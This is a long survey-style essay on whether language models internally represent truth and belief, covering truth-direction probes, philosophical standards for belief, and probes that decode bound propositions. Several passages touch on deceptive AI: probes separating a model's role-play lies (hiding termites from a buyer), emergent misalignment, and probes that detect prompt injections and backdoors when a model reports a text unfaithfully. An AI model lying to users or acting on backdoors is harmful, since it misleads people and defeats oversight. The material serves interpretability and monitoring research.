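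Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors in LLaMA3-8B, at layer 12 of 32, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. The general direction was accurate on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but had close to 0% accuracy on negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

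A later experiment on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is consistent with the algebra. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. A direction estimated from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The separately estimated affirmative and negated directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415, where 1 means that vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they are opposite. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, these directions are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. A negative cosine between them means that t_P is longer than t_G, which is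 the condition under which the ranking should reverse.

Bürger and colleagues found that two directions, t_G and t_P, accounted for most of the truth-related variation, and adding statements with "and" and "or" did not produce a third. They then removed both directions from the training activations and trained new probes on what was left. A probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred elsewhere. So LLaMA3-8B also has cues that correlate with truth within one topic. Their best classifier had limited transfer to new sentence structures, with 94% accuracy on unseen topics but 75% on "and" and "or" statements.

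Their classifier separated the model's own lies from its honest replies with about 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The replies came from role-playing scenarios, such as one in which the model played an estate agent with a reason to hide termites from a buyer. There were only 104 replies, all from one model.

### The same sentences at different layers

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to a model Bürger and colleagues used.

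From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences. But their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, before recovering in the middle layers. Testing only on affirmative sentences would have made layer 4 look as good as any later layer.

The two directions change in size across layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P, which was shrinking. In the two-direction equation these shares are proportional to the directions' squared lengths, so a probe trained on affirmative sentences should reverse its labels on negated ones at layer 7 and be near chance on them at layer 12. Both groups' results fit this prediction. Bürger and colleagues had found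 that negated statements do not separate along the affirmative direction at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the computation rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

Marks and Tegmark had earlier reported some support for this idea in an appendix. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false sentences about cities is opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and finally they are the same.

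Poulis and colleagues are not quite right to describe the early probes as mainly capturing polarity. Every sentence in the negated test set has the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a signal that almost perfectly follows the truth of the unnegated claim, or the match between city and country.

### Counting and arithmetic

The other tasks in the study require more than recalling a fact. The table lists all nine and gives the share of the total variation in Llama-3.1-8B's layer 25 activations that lay along each task's own probe direction.

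| What the statement requires | Share along the probe direction |
|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.0% |
| One fact with "not" | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% |
| Two counts over six cities | 1.1% |
| One arithmetic operation | 1.0% |
| Two operations | 0.7% |
| Three operations | 0.5% |

A probe still separated correct from incorrect one-step sums well at this layer, so a signal can be readable even when its share is small. But the signal for arithmetic appeared much later in the network than the signal for simple facts, and it weakened with each added operation. A probe trained on two-step sums had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step sums.

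Counting caused a sharper drop in probe performance. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" behaved like two facts joined by "and", probably because a model can check each city without keeping a count. The drop appeared with three-city lists, and longer lists made little further difference. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on them.

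Poulis and colleagues argue that the score of 0.82 rules out the model's lack of ability as the reason transfer failed. This seems too strong. They did not check how often the models answer such questions correctly, and with a score of 0.82 there could still be many statements for which the model had no correct verdict to represent. If an eight-billion-parameter model can't keep count, its activations can't contain the right answer in any direction. Harder statements are also longer, which the researchers acknowledge could affect the probes.

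However, a probe trained on arithmetic can transfer to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-step sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of statement about cities. "37 + 15 = 52" shares almost no words with a sentence about Paris, so this is good evidence that some signal for correctness is common to both.

### Questions and premises

Most of these experiments show the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and probed the last token. For simple facts, the truth directions they found with the question were almost at right angles to those from bare statements. Several differently worded questions gave similar directions, including one that asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and one that called for yes or no.

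The control experiments leave it unclear whether asking about truth changes how the model represents truth. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. When they replaced the question with a meaningless phrase but kept "Answer:", the directions moved, though less than with the full prompt. Much of the change may therefore come from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to reply. Marks and Tegmark had avoided that position because the activation there directly encodes the model's answer.

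Without the question, probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple facts, but with it they reached 0.96. The control prompts didn't produce this improvement, so the question itself affected transfer. Perhaps the model represents correctness more uniformly when it is prompted to judge the statement, which would fit Burns and colleagues' warning that their method requires the model to be actively evaluating its input.

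Earlier sentences in a prompt can also move a statement along a truth direction. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". The models were not given the picture, so only the premise supported the hypothesis. The premise generally affected the probes' output for the hypothesis. Shifting the premise's activations along a probe's direction also changed the hypothesis's position along that direction, which suggests that the models use the direction to draw inferences and not only to label statements.

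The probes' outputs changed after relevant premises, as a representation of belief should, because beliefs should respond to evidence. But the outputs also changed after unrelated premises, and even after premises made of random characters. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the data. These probes read a judgement that the model makes while processing the text, partly contaminated by the surrounding words, rather than a label that it looks up.

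### More varied training data

A probe trained on one kind of statement might fail on others because no general truth direction exists, or because its training data let it rely on something other than truth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these explanations in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from quiz questions to summaries. They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA and 54% on eight other datasets. Probes trained on many datasets reached about 70% on kinds of task they hadn't seen. Increasing the variety of training data helped much more than increasing the amount, and about ten examples per dataset were enough.

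Seventy percent is well above chance but not far above the 63% that LLaMA2-7b-chat averaged on the same eight datasets when simply asked whether answers were correct. The result is also weaker evidence for a single direction than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues joined outputs from several places in the network into one list and trained a linear probe on it. Such a probe can add up a separate signal from each place and still produce a single flat boundary.

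Poulis and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Bao and colleagues' *Probing the geometry of truth* (2025), where truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from several question-answering benchmarks in five models with one to eight billion parameters. Each direction was the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, using up to 50 questions per benchmark. The directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were mostly close to perpendicular, with a highest cosine of about 0.31, and the researchers concluded that models have separate representations of correctness.

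Their transfer results only partly support this. In two models, the direction from science questions improved answers on school biology by about 20 percentage points over picking the answer the model rated most probable, which would be odd if the science and biology directions were unrelated. The biology benchmark supplied only 10 to 30 examples, and noise in either estimate pulls the cosine between two directions towards zero even when the underlying directions are the same. TruthfulQA's direction looks more separate, since in three models the science direction improved answers there by 5 to 13 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved them by 38 to 45.

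The difference has at least two possible explanations. Models might represent resistance to misconceptions separately from factual correctness. Alternatively, directions trained on ordinary facts might partly follow common belief, as Levinstein and Herrmann feared, which would matter for TruthfulQA because its wrong answers are often the popular ones.

Vicidomini measured how much a single direction misses by comparing it with a full linear probe on the same activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single direction scored 0.938 and the full probe 0.989 on 45 pairs of well-known facts. On more obscure facts, most of which the model couldn't reproduce when asked to complete the sentence, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854. On a mixture of obscure facts and TruthfulQA questions, they were 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions for facts the model has learned less well.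 The evidence is thin, since the gap grew only from 0.051 on well-known facts to 0.062 on obscure ones. The gap of 0.203 on the mixture is much larger, but it suggests that different kinds of material have partly different directions.

Removing the final full stop shrank the average gap between the single direction and the full probe from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and the probe can detect which word it is. An experimenter who left out the full stop could have mistaken this effect of punctuation for evidence that truth is one-dimensional.

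All these probes divide statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad objected to this in *The trilemma of truth in large language models* (2025) and added a third class for statements that are neither. A two-way probe has to score even a statement about an invented city, and the score may look like mild belief or disbelief when the model has no information about the city. Poulis and colleagues note that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe also uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement instead of just the last.

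### One mark or several signals

These results may mean that a model computes a single marker of truth gradually, with early layers detecting whether the words go together and later layers computing what the whole sentence means and whether it is true. This would explain why the direction reverses on negated sentences and why the reversal disappears in the middle layers. It also fits the findings that "larger than" and "smaller than" share a direction only in the largest LLaMA-2 model, and that probes transfer from statements about sums to statements about cities.

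In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how training could produce such a mark. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then, more slowly, learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next. They report supporting evidence from ordinary language models. But learning to predict text could also produce several marks if real texts tend to be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another.

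On the other reading, models have several signals, each tied to a subject or kind of task, and probes find whichever their training data favour. This explains why cues about cities remained after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, and why the gap on Vicidomini's mixed material was large. In *The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* (2026), Ying and colleagues propose a compromise in which models encode truth at different levels of generality, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

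A model can have both a shared mark and local cues, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. For short statements of familiar facts, the evidence favours a shared mark that finishes forming in the middle layers. For counting, longer calculations and popular misconceptions, the question is open, mainly because the experiments rarely establish that the model judged the statements correctly. A better test would use larger models, include only statements that they judge correctly, and measure transfer at every layer.

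A shared mark fits a sentence-like format, though a system that consults a map could also produce one. One of Bürger and colleagues' observations counts against treating the direction t_P as more specific evidence for sentences, a conclusion none of these researchers draws. The argument for it would be that in a language of thought, "Paris is not in France" contains "Paris is in France", so a system might judge the inner sentence first and then reverse the result. The order of the layers fits this, since t_P is strong early and t_G later. But true and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate only along t_G. These comparisons are affirmative, so they should separate along t_P if it represented the verdict before any reversal. The result is easier to explain if t_P tracks association, because two numbers are about as closely associated in a false comparison as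 in a true one.

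## Four standards for a belief representation, and a test of them

Truth, common belief and association between words can each produce a direction that separates true sentences from false ones, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone whether it has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who had tested the early probes on negated sentences, propose four requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025): accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

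### Why they look inside the model

Decision theorists usually work out people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for a language model, which can't collect the dollar and might not care about money. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because models did not plan far ahead. But researchers can read and edit every number inside a model and restart it with no memory of the last trial.

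The point about behaviour is now dated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines how coherently models behave when they screen patients for chronic kidney disease, play the bluffing game Werewolf and forecast the results of social science experiments. It concludes that, at least in such settings, "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. This doesn't show what format the beliefs take, since a model could behave coherently whether it represents them as a list or a map.

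### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Accuracy means that a probe reading the representation should mostly give correct answers to questions whose answers the model ought to know. This standard matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be fairer to a model trained on misleading text. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. Testing accuracy also requires questions with settled answers, so the test set can't include "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though a researcher might want to know whether a model believes it.

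A coherent representation is consistent and, if it comes in degrees of confidence, roughly obeys the laws of probability. It should also give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both describe the same arrangement. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the method should work on sentences joined by "and" or negated with "not", a property they call richness. Without coherence, there is no clear answer to what the model believes. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was accurate on ordinary sentences but failed the coherence standard on sentences containing "not".

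Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. The weakness of this check is that many things other than belief are also coherent. For example, a representation of what is true in a novel set in London could be perfectly consistent but wrong about the real city.

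Uniformity means that one decoding method should work whatever the subject. If a model used one direction for cities and the reverse of it for numbers, that would count as two methods. This standard matters because researchers want to learn what models believe about questions the researchers can't answer themselves, so they have to train their probes on other questions. Bürger and colleagues' direction t_P separated true from false on new topics, so it is uniform in this sense, but it is incoherent because it misclassified almost every negated statement.

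The last standard, use, requires the model to use the representation as it would use a belief. This is harder to test than the use of a grammatical feature. If a researcher edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should switch from predicting "are" to predicting "is". No such simple prediction exists for beliefs, because true beliefs help a model both to inform and to deceive, and these require different outputs. An effect on the output is also not enough to meet the standard. A direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from likely and unlikely text changed the model's answers about truth, even though it classified truth poorly.

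A probe can also follow a model's answers closely without having found what produces them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the outputs of truth probes shifted in the same direction. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. Even a probe at the answer position accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect, although its output had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer.

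Ghosh used only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, so the models may still hold a verdict in some form that survives the removal. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports instead that role-play mainly changed what models said. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely, also moved false statements towards the region where the probes placed true ones. The two studies differ on how far role-play changes probe readings, but in both, the model's answer can change without the truth direction causing the change.

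### Harding's three criteria

Harding had asked a similar question about grammatical properties, such as whether a noun is plural, in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

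Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion with their accuracy criterion, and Harding's use criterion with their own. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because a model that can mark sentences as true can also mark false ones as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion for a different reason. Harding wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything on its own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Whether a pattern represents something then depends on what the model is doing at the time, which makes explanations less general.

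Harding's criteria apply to a map unchanged. An activation can carry information about Oslo's latitude, the model can use that information, and that information can be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein note that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for grammatical properties. Format also matters most for these two standards, because coherence concerns relations between sentences and uniformity concerns whether all sentences share one kind of mark.

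### A tag or a set of possibilities

Herrmann and Levinstein say a model represents truth if it can "internally tag a sentence as true or false", either outright or with a degree of confidence, and the tag helps determine what the model writes. This is close to Fodor's belief box, but the definition does not require the tagged item to have the inner grammar Fodor thought it had.

No probe could read a correct tag from every sentence. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) adapts his argument to probes. A simple version uses the sentence "The probe labels this sentence false". If the probe labels it true, the sentence is false, and if the probe labels it false, the sentence is true. The probe is wrong either way, whether or not it is linear. This rules out a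 perfect probe but barely affects the four standards, which come in degrees and require accuracy only where the model should know the answer. A map of cities avoids the problem only because it can't express such a sentence.

In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest an alternative to tags. Most researchers have measured belief in sentences, but it might be better to study how the model itself represents possibility, "in a way that is more natively propositional". They don't develop the idea. Decision theorists commonly represent possibility by treating a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. A thinker spreads its confidence over the situations, and its confidence in a proposition is the total confidence it gives to the situations in that set.

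Suppose a model considers three ways in which Oslo, Paris and Rome might lie from north to south.

| Order from north to south | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Oslo, Paris, Rome | 0.7 |
| Oslo, Rome, Paris | 0.2 |
| Paris, Oslo, Rome | 0.1 |

The model's confidence that Oslo is north of Paris is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and its confidence that Paris is north of Rome is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The model is certain that Oslo is north of Rome. It stores none of these claims separately, and their probabilities can't conflict. If it learns that Paris is north of Rome, it drops the middle row and rescales the others to 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Its confidence that Oslo is north of Paris then falls from 0.9 to 0.875 without a separate update.

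In this store, as in a map, one change alters many claims at once. The store can also represent ignorance, which a single map can't easily do. A researcher looking for it would need to find the possibilities and their weights, and a probe that gives one output per sentence might miss them.

### A map with no common mark

Herrmann and Levinstein do not apply their standards to map-like representations, but these are a useful test of the standards. Imagine a model that stores cities as coordinates, historical events as dates on a timeline and family relations as a tree, and never labels a sentence true or false. To continue "The night train from Rome to Oslo heads", it compares the two cities' latitudes and writes "north".

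Such a model could do well on accuracy. A researcher who had found the coordinates could use them to judge "Oslo is north of Rome" and check the answer in an atlas. The answers would also be consistent, since "Rome is south of Oslo" depends on the same two numbers. It is less clear whether the model meets the richness standard, because to judge "Oslo is north of Rome and Napoleon was born after Mozart", researchers would have to read two separate stores and combine the results themselves. The model does use its map, because moving Oslo far enough south on it would send the train in the other direction.

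Uniformity fails for linear probes even within geography, because each claim about which of two cities is further north needs its own set of weights. Yet subtracting the second city's northward coordinate from the first's works for all such claims. Subtraction also works for dates, but not for the family tree, which requires following links from parent to child.

Herrmann and Levinstein come closer to saying that this model's beliefs are inconvenient to read than that it has none. They allow that a model might track truth in a "more elaborate and piecemeal way", in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of belief. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to researchers, and what satisfies it depends on the methods available. For example, truth might appear in later layers for more complex sentences. If researchers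 had a theory of which layer to read for each sentence, the representation could still count as highly uniform.

That seems the right answer, though it fits awkwardly with their closing remark that attributing beliefs would be unhelpful, or much less helpful, if no representation met the four standards. The imagined model has internal states that track how things are and guide what it writes. It would be odd if those states became beliefs only once someone worked out how to read the family tree.

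Still, uniformity is more than a convenience, because if researchers could use a different decoder for every claim, the decoders could supply the answers. An activation that only identified the sentence "Oslo is north of Rome" would be enough, since the decoder for that sentence could be set to output "true". The subtraction rule avoids this problem because it contains no facts about cities. A good test for a map is therefore whether one fixed rule can recover many claims, including claims about cities that weren't used to find the rule. This test requires a form of uniformity, but not a common truth mark.

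Levinstein has elsewhere accepted a kind of representation that suits maps better. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss several conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, including that the structure of internal states should mirror the structure of what they represent. They argue that language models meet this condition for colours and directions. But they think that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have them inconclusive. Finding that a model's internal states are structured like a map, rather than a list of tagged sentences, would not settle whether it has those dispositions.

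Some recent experiments suggest that real models may be piecemeal to some degree. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) identifies two mechanisms that encode truthfulness and finds that a model's internal representations distinguish between them. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) sorts activations from models' step-by-step reasoning into clusters and trains a separate linear probe for each, because a single probe would do poorly if the activations lay in several disconnected regions. It concludes that truth is "likely piecewise linear", meaning that a flat boundary works within each region but not across all of them.

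A procedure that first identifies the cluster and then applies the matching probe could be uniform in Herrmann and Levinstein's flexible sense. But several probes can fit the training data more closely than a single probe can, so the procedure needs to work on new material before it counts as evidence about how the model stores truth.

### Testing models against the standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to decoder-only models, the type behind today's chatbots. They used linear probes with controls on both the residual stream and single attention heads, which move information between tokens. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, each head scores tokens by how well they match what is relevant at that point, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. A probe on one head therefore reads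 only one of the contributions that a probe on the residual stream reads as a sum.

| Standard | Mendozza and Søgaard's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering activations along the probes' directions | Reliably changed later behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

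The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes (states such as believing that Paris is in France) on some standard accounts of belief. One is minimal functionalism, which roughly says that a state is a belief if it plays a few basic roles of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein were less favourable in their own paper. Marks and Tegmark had found different directions for affirmative and negated sentences, and Herrmann and Levinstein saw this as weak evidence against uniformity.

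The accuracy result depends least on the choice of probe. If a linear probe with good controls can recover truth, the information is there in an easily readable form. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because a model might represent truth in a way that no linear probe can recover.

This makes the moderate score on coherence weak evidence against a map, even though a map's own verdicts would be coherent. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris is not in France" 0.35, which add up to 1.15 instead of 1. The model might be slightly incoherent, or the probe might be misreading a coherent model. Calibrating the probe helps, because about 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 will then be true, but it can be right on average and still wrong about this pair.

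The result on use shows that moving activations along the probe's direction is enough to change what the model does, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Ghosh's experiment gives a reason to doubt that it always does. Steering along a straight line also suits a tag better than a map. Adding a fixed amount of "true" to an activation makes sense if truth is a single quantity, but there is no single direction in which to move a map to make an arbitrary sentence true.

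Uniformity depends even more on the method, because training on diverse data can produce a common direction when the model has no common mark. Suppose a model marks truth along u for statements about cities and along v for sums, where u and v are at right angles and have length 1. Relative to the average, a city statement's activation is τu and a sum's is τv, where τ is 1 for true and −1 for false. A linear probe trained on both subjects can point along u + v, which gives

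(u + v)·τu = τ

(u + v)·τv = τ

The probe classifies both subjects perfectly. Steering along u + v also changes the answers on both, because it moves the activation along both directions. But on a third subject, whose direction is at right angles to u and v, the probe's score is always 0.

A stricter test would leave whole subjects out of the probe's training data, as Liu and colleagues did. Researchers could also find a direction using only statements about cities, then check whether steering along it changes the model's answers to sums. Steering should change those answers if the two subjects share a mark, but it would not in the example above.

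All these tests rely on sentences, which limits what they can show about format. A model could pass all four by tagging each statement as true or false as it reads it, even if the lasting information behind the tag is stored as a map. To test for this, a researcher would have to change where the model places Oslo and see whether its verdict on "Oslo is north of Rome" changes too.

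## Reading structured propositions: who lives where, and who believes what

A model could mark every sentence true or false and still lack a sentence-like format, because a mark on a whole sentence carries no information about its parts. In Fodor's picture, each item in the belief box has parts that recur in other items and a structure that determines how they combine. For example, "Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru" has the same names and countries as "Greg lives in Peru and Laura lives in Italy", so a model that registered only which people and countries a text mentions could not tell the two apart.

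Researchers have mostly used short invented texts to look for the parts and structure of propositions in language models. A model can't have memorised where an invented character lives, so it has to keep that information in its activations.

### Chests and beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked in two small models, BART and T5, for facts such as contains(chest, key), in which the relation "contains" links a chest and a key. The texts came from two miniature worlds. In TextWorld, a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. If a chest holds only a key and the text continues "You pick up the key", a reader has to infer that the chest is now empty. In Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them.

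The probe compared two lists of numbers. The first, h, was the average activation over the words that mention an object. The second, s, represented the fact to test. To get s, the researchers wrote the fact as an English sentence, ran it through the same language model and averaged the activations. The probe then computed

score = s·(Wh) + b

where W is a grid of weights that turns h into a new list of the same length, and b is a constant. In TextWorld, it computed one score each for "true", "false" and "unknown" and chose the highest. In Alchemy, it chose the best-matching description of each beaker. The same weights served every fact, so the probe did not have a separate decoder for each one.

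| Method | Alchemy: single beakers | Alchemy: all beakers | TextWorld: single objects or pairs | TextWorld: whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

An object counts as correct only if the probe gets every fact about it right. The scores for getting all the beakers right are low partly because errors add up. A probe that is right about each of seven beakers 75.5% of the time, with independent errors, will get all seven right only 14% of the time. But simply assuming that nothing changed would give the right answer for 62.7% of beakers. The probe on BART was wrong about 13% of the beakers that the instructions left alone and 45% of those they changed.

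An intervention gives better evidence that the models keep track of the beakers. Li and colleagues wrote two texts with the same starting beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second beaker drained. They took T5's activations for the first text and replaced only those at the description of the second beaker with activations from the second text. Of the instructions T5 then wrote, 75% made sense if both beakers were empty, although neither text described them that way. Without the replacement, 38% did for one text and 29% for the other.

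In Alchemy, probes could read a beaker's state almost only from the words describing that beaker, which suggests that the model keeps a separate record for each beaker. In TextWorld, however, probes could read facts about one object nearly as well from mentions of another. A connected representation would explain this, but so would copying the same facts to many places.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) treats the experiment as a study of belief and notes that the TextWorld probe could distinguish propositions known to be false from those the text had not yet settled. This is weak evidence against the idea that beliefs are stored as a simple map, since such a map tends not to separate the two.

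The probe's design also favoured sentences. When the researchers described each beaker by its number and the amount of each colour instead of encoding an English sentence, accuracy on BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7%. The probe did worst on compass directions, misclassifying 11.8% of claims such as east-of(kitchen, bedroom), compared with 1.2% of claims that one thing is in another. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the text gives locations less explicitly, but the probe also averaged the activations of the two rooms. If each activation contained a coordinate, the average would give the midpoint between the rooms but not which one is further east, so the probe could have missed a map in the activations.

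*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested what models predict instead of probing them, and found less evidence that they track the state of the world. It concluded that the models either don't capture this state or don't use it.

### Matching labels

Li and colleagues tested whole facts, so their results don't show how a model joins the parts of a fact. Feng and Steinhardt studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), using texts such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model binds, or links, each person to the right country by giving both the same label, called a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose binding ID matches his.

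The labels are vectors that the model adds to the activations:

activation of name e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation of country a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The first term depends on the particular name or country, and the second only on which pair it belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two pairs' labels by averaging over 500 texts, so that the effects of particular names and countries cancelled out. They then swapped the countries' labels in LLaMA-30b without changing the countries themselves. If the account is right, the model's output should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' labels had the same effect. Swapping both sets should make the labels match again, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Using random vectors of the same length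 instead had almost no effect.

The labels are also reusable, as a sentence-like format requires. In texts with three pairs, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on names and countries, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and about 30% with no labels. But unlike grammatical roles, the labels lie in a continuous space, so two of them can be nearly the same, and the model then confuses the pairs.

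Binding IDs explain only part of how models link items. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound the items differently. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, could reliably retrieve an item by its position near the beginning and end of the text but not in the middle. There, the models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the item paired with it, and a reflexive one, which points to the item directly.

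### From Greg and Italy to LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used binding to read whole propositions from Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each input text contained six propositions, giving the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

They first built a name probe. For each name, they averaged activations from texts containing it and subtracted the average over all names to get one direction per name. At each token of a new text, the probe computes a weighted sum for every name and returns the name with the highest score, or nothing if no score passes a threshold. Suppose it returns Greg at one token and Laura at another, and a country probe built the same way returns Italy.

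The next step is to find out who lives in Italy. The researchers identified a binding subspace, a set of directions that carries the labels, and confirmed by intervention that it affects which things the model links. As a simplified example, suppose that in this subspace Greg's activation has coordinates (1, 0), Laura's has (0, 1) and Italy's has (0.9, 0.2). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.9 between Italy and Greg and 0.2 between Italy and Laura, so the method returns LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

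The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts and on Spanish translations. They scored each list of propositions by the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the probe's list and the correct list divided by the number in either. If the correct list has six propositions and the probe's list has five of them plus a wrong one, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly.

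On ordinary texts, the probes offered no clear advantage over asking the model. They were more useful when something distorted the model's answers. Feng and colleagues tested prompt injections (text inserted to mislead the model), backdoors (bad behaviour the model has been trained to show when a trigger appears) and gender bias. In all three cases, the decoded propositions matched the text better than the model's answers did. For example, a biased model might answer that Laura is the nurse even though its activations link "nurse" to Greg.

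Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent the text faithfully but report it unfaithfully. The probes read the model's activations at the words of the text, though, so they may miss a bias that enters only when the model composes its answer. Representing what a text says also doesn't imply believing it, since a model that reads "Greg lives on the moon" may well bind Greg to the moon without taking this to be true.

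Some of the structure also comes from the method itself. The researchers infer the relation "lives in" from the type of word, without probing for it, which works because every country in these texts is somebody's home. The same procedure would presumably return LivesIn(Greg, Italy) for "Greg has never lived in Italy". Matching labels could group Abdel with Louise in "Abdel drove Louise", but something else would have to record their roles, such as who was driving. Feng and colleagues leave roles and changes of state to future work.

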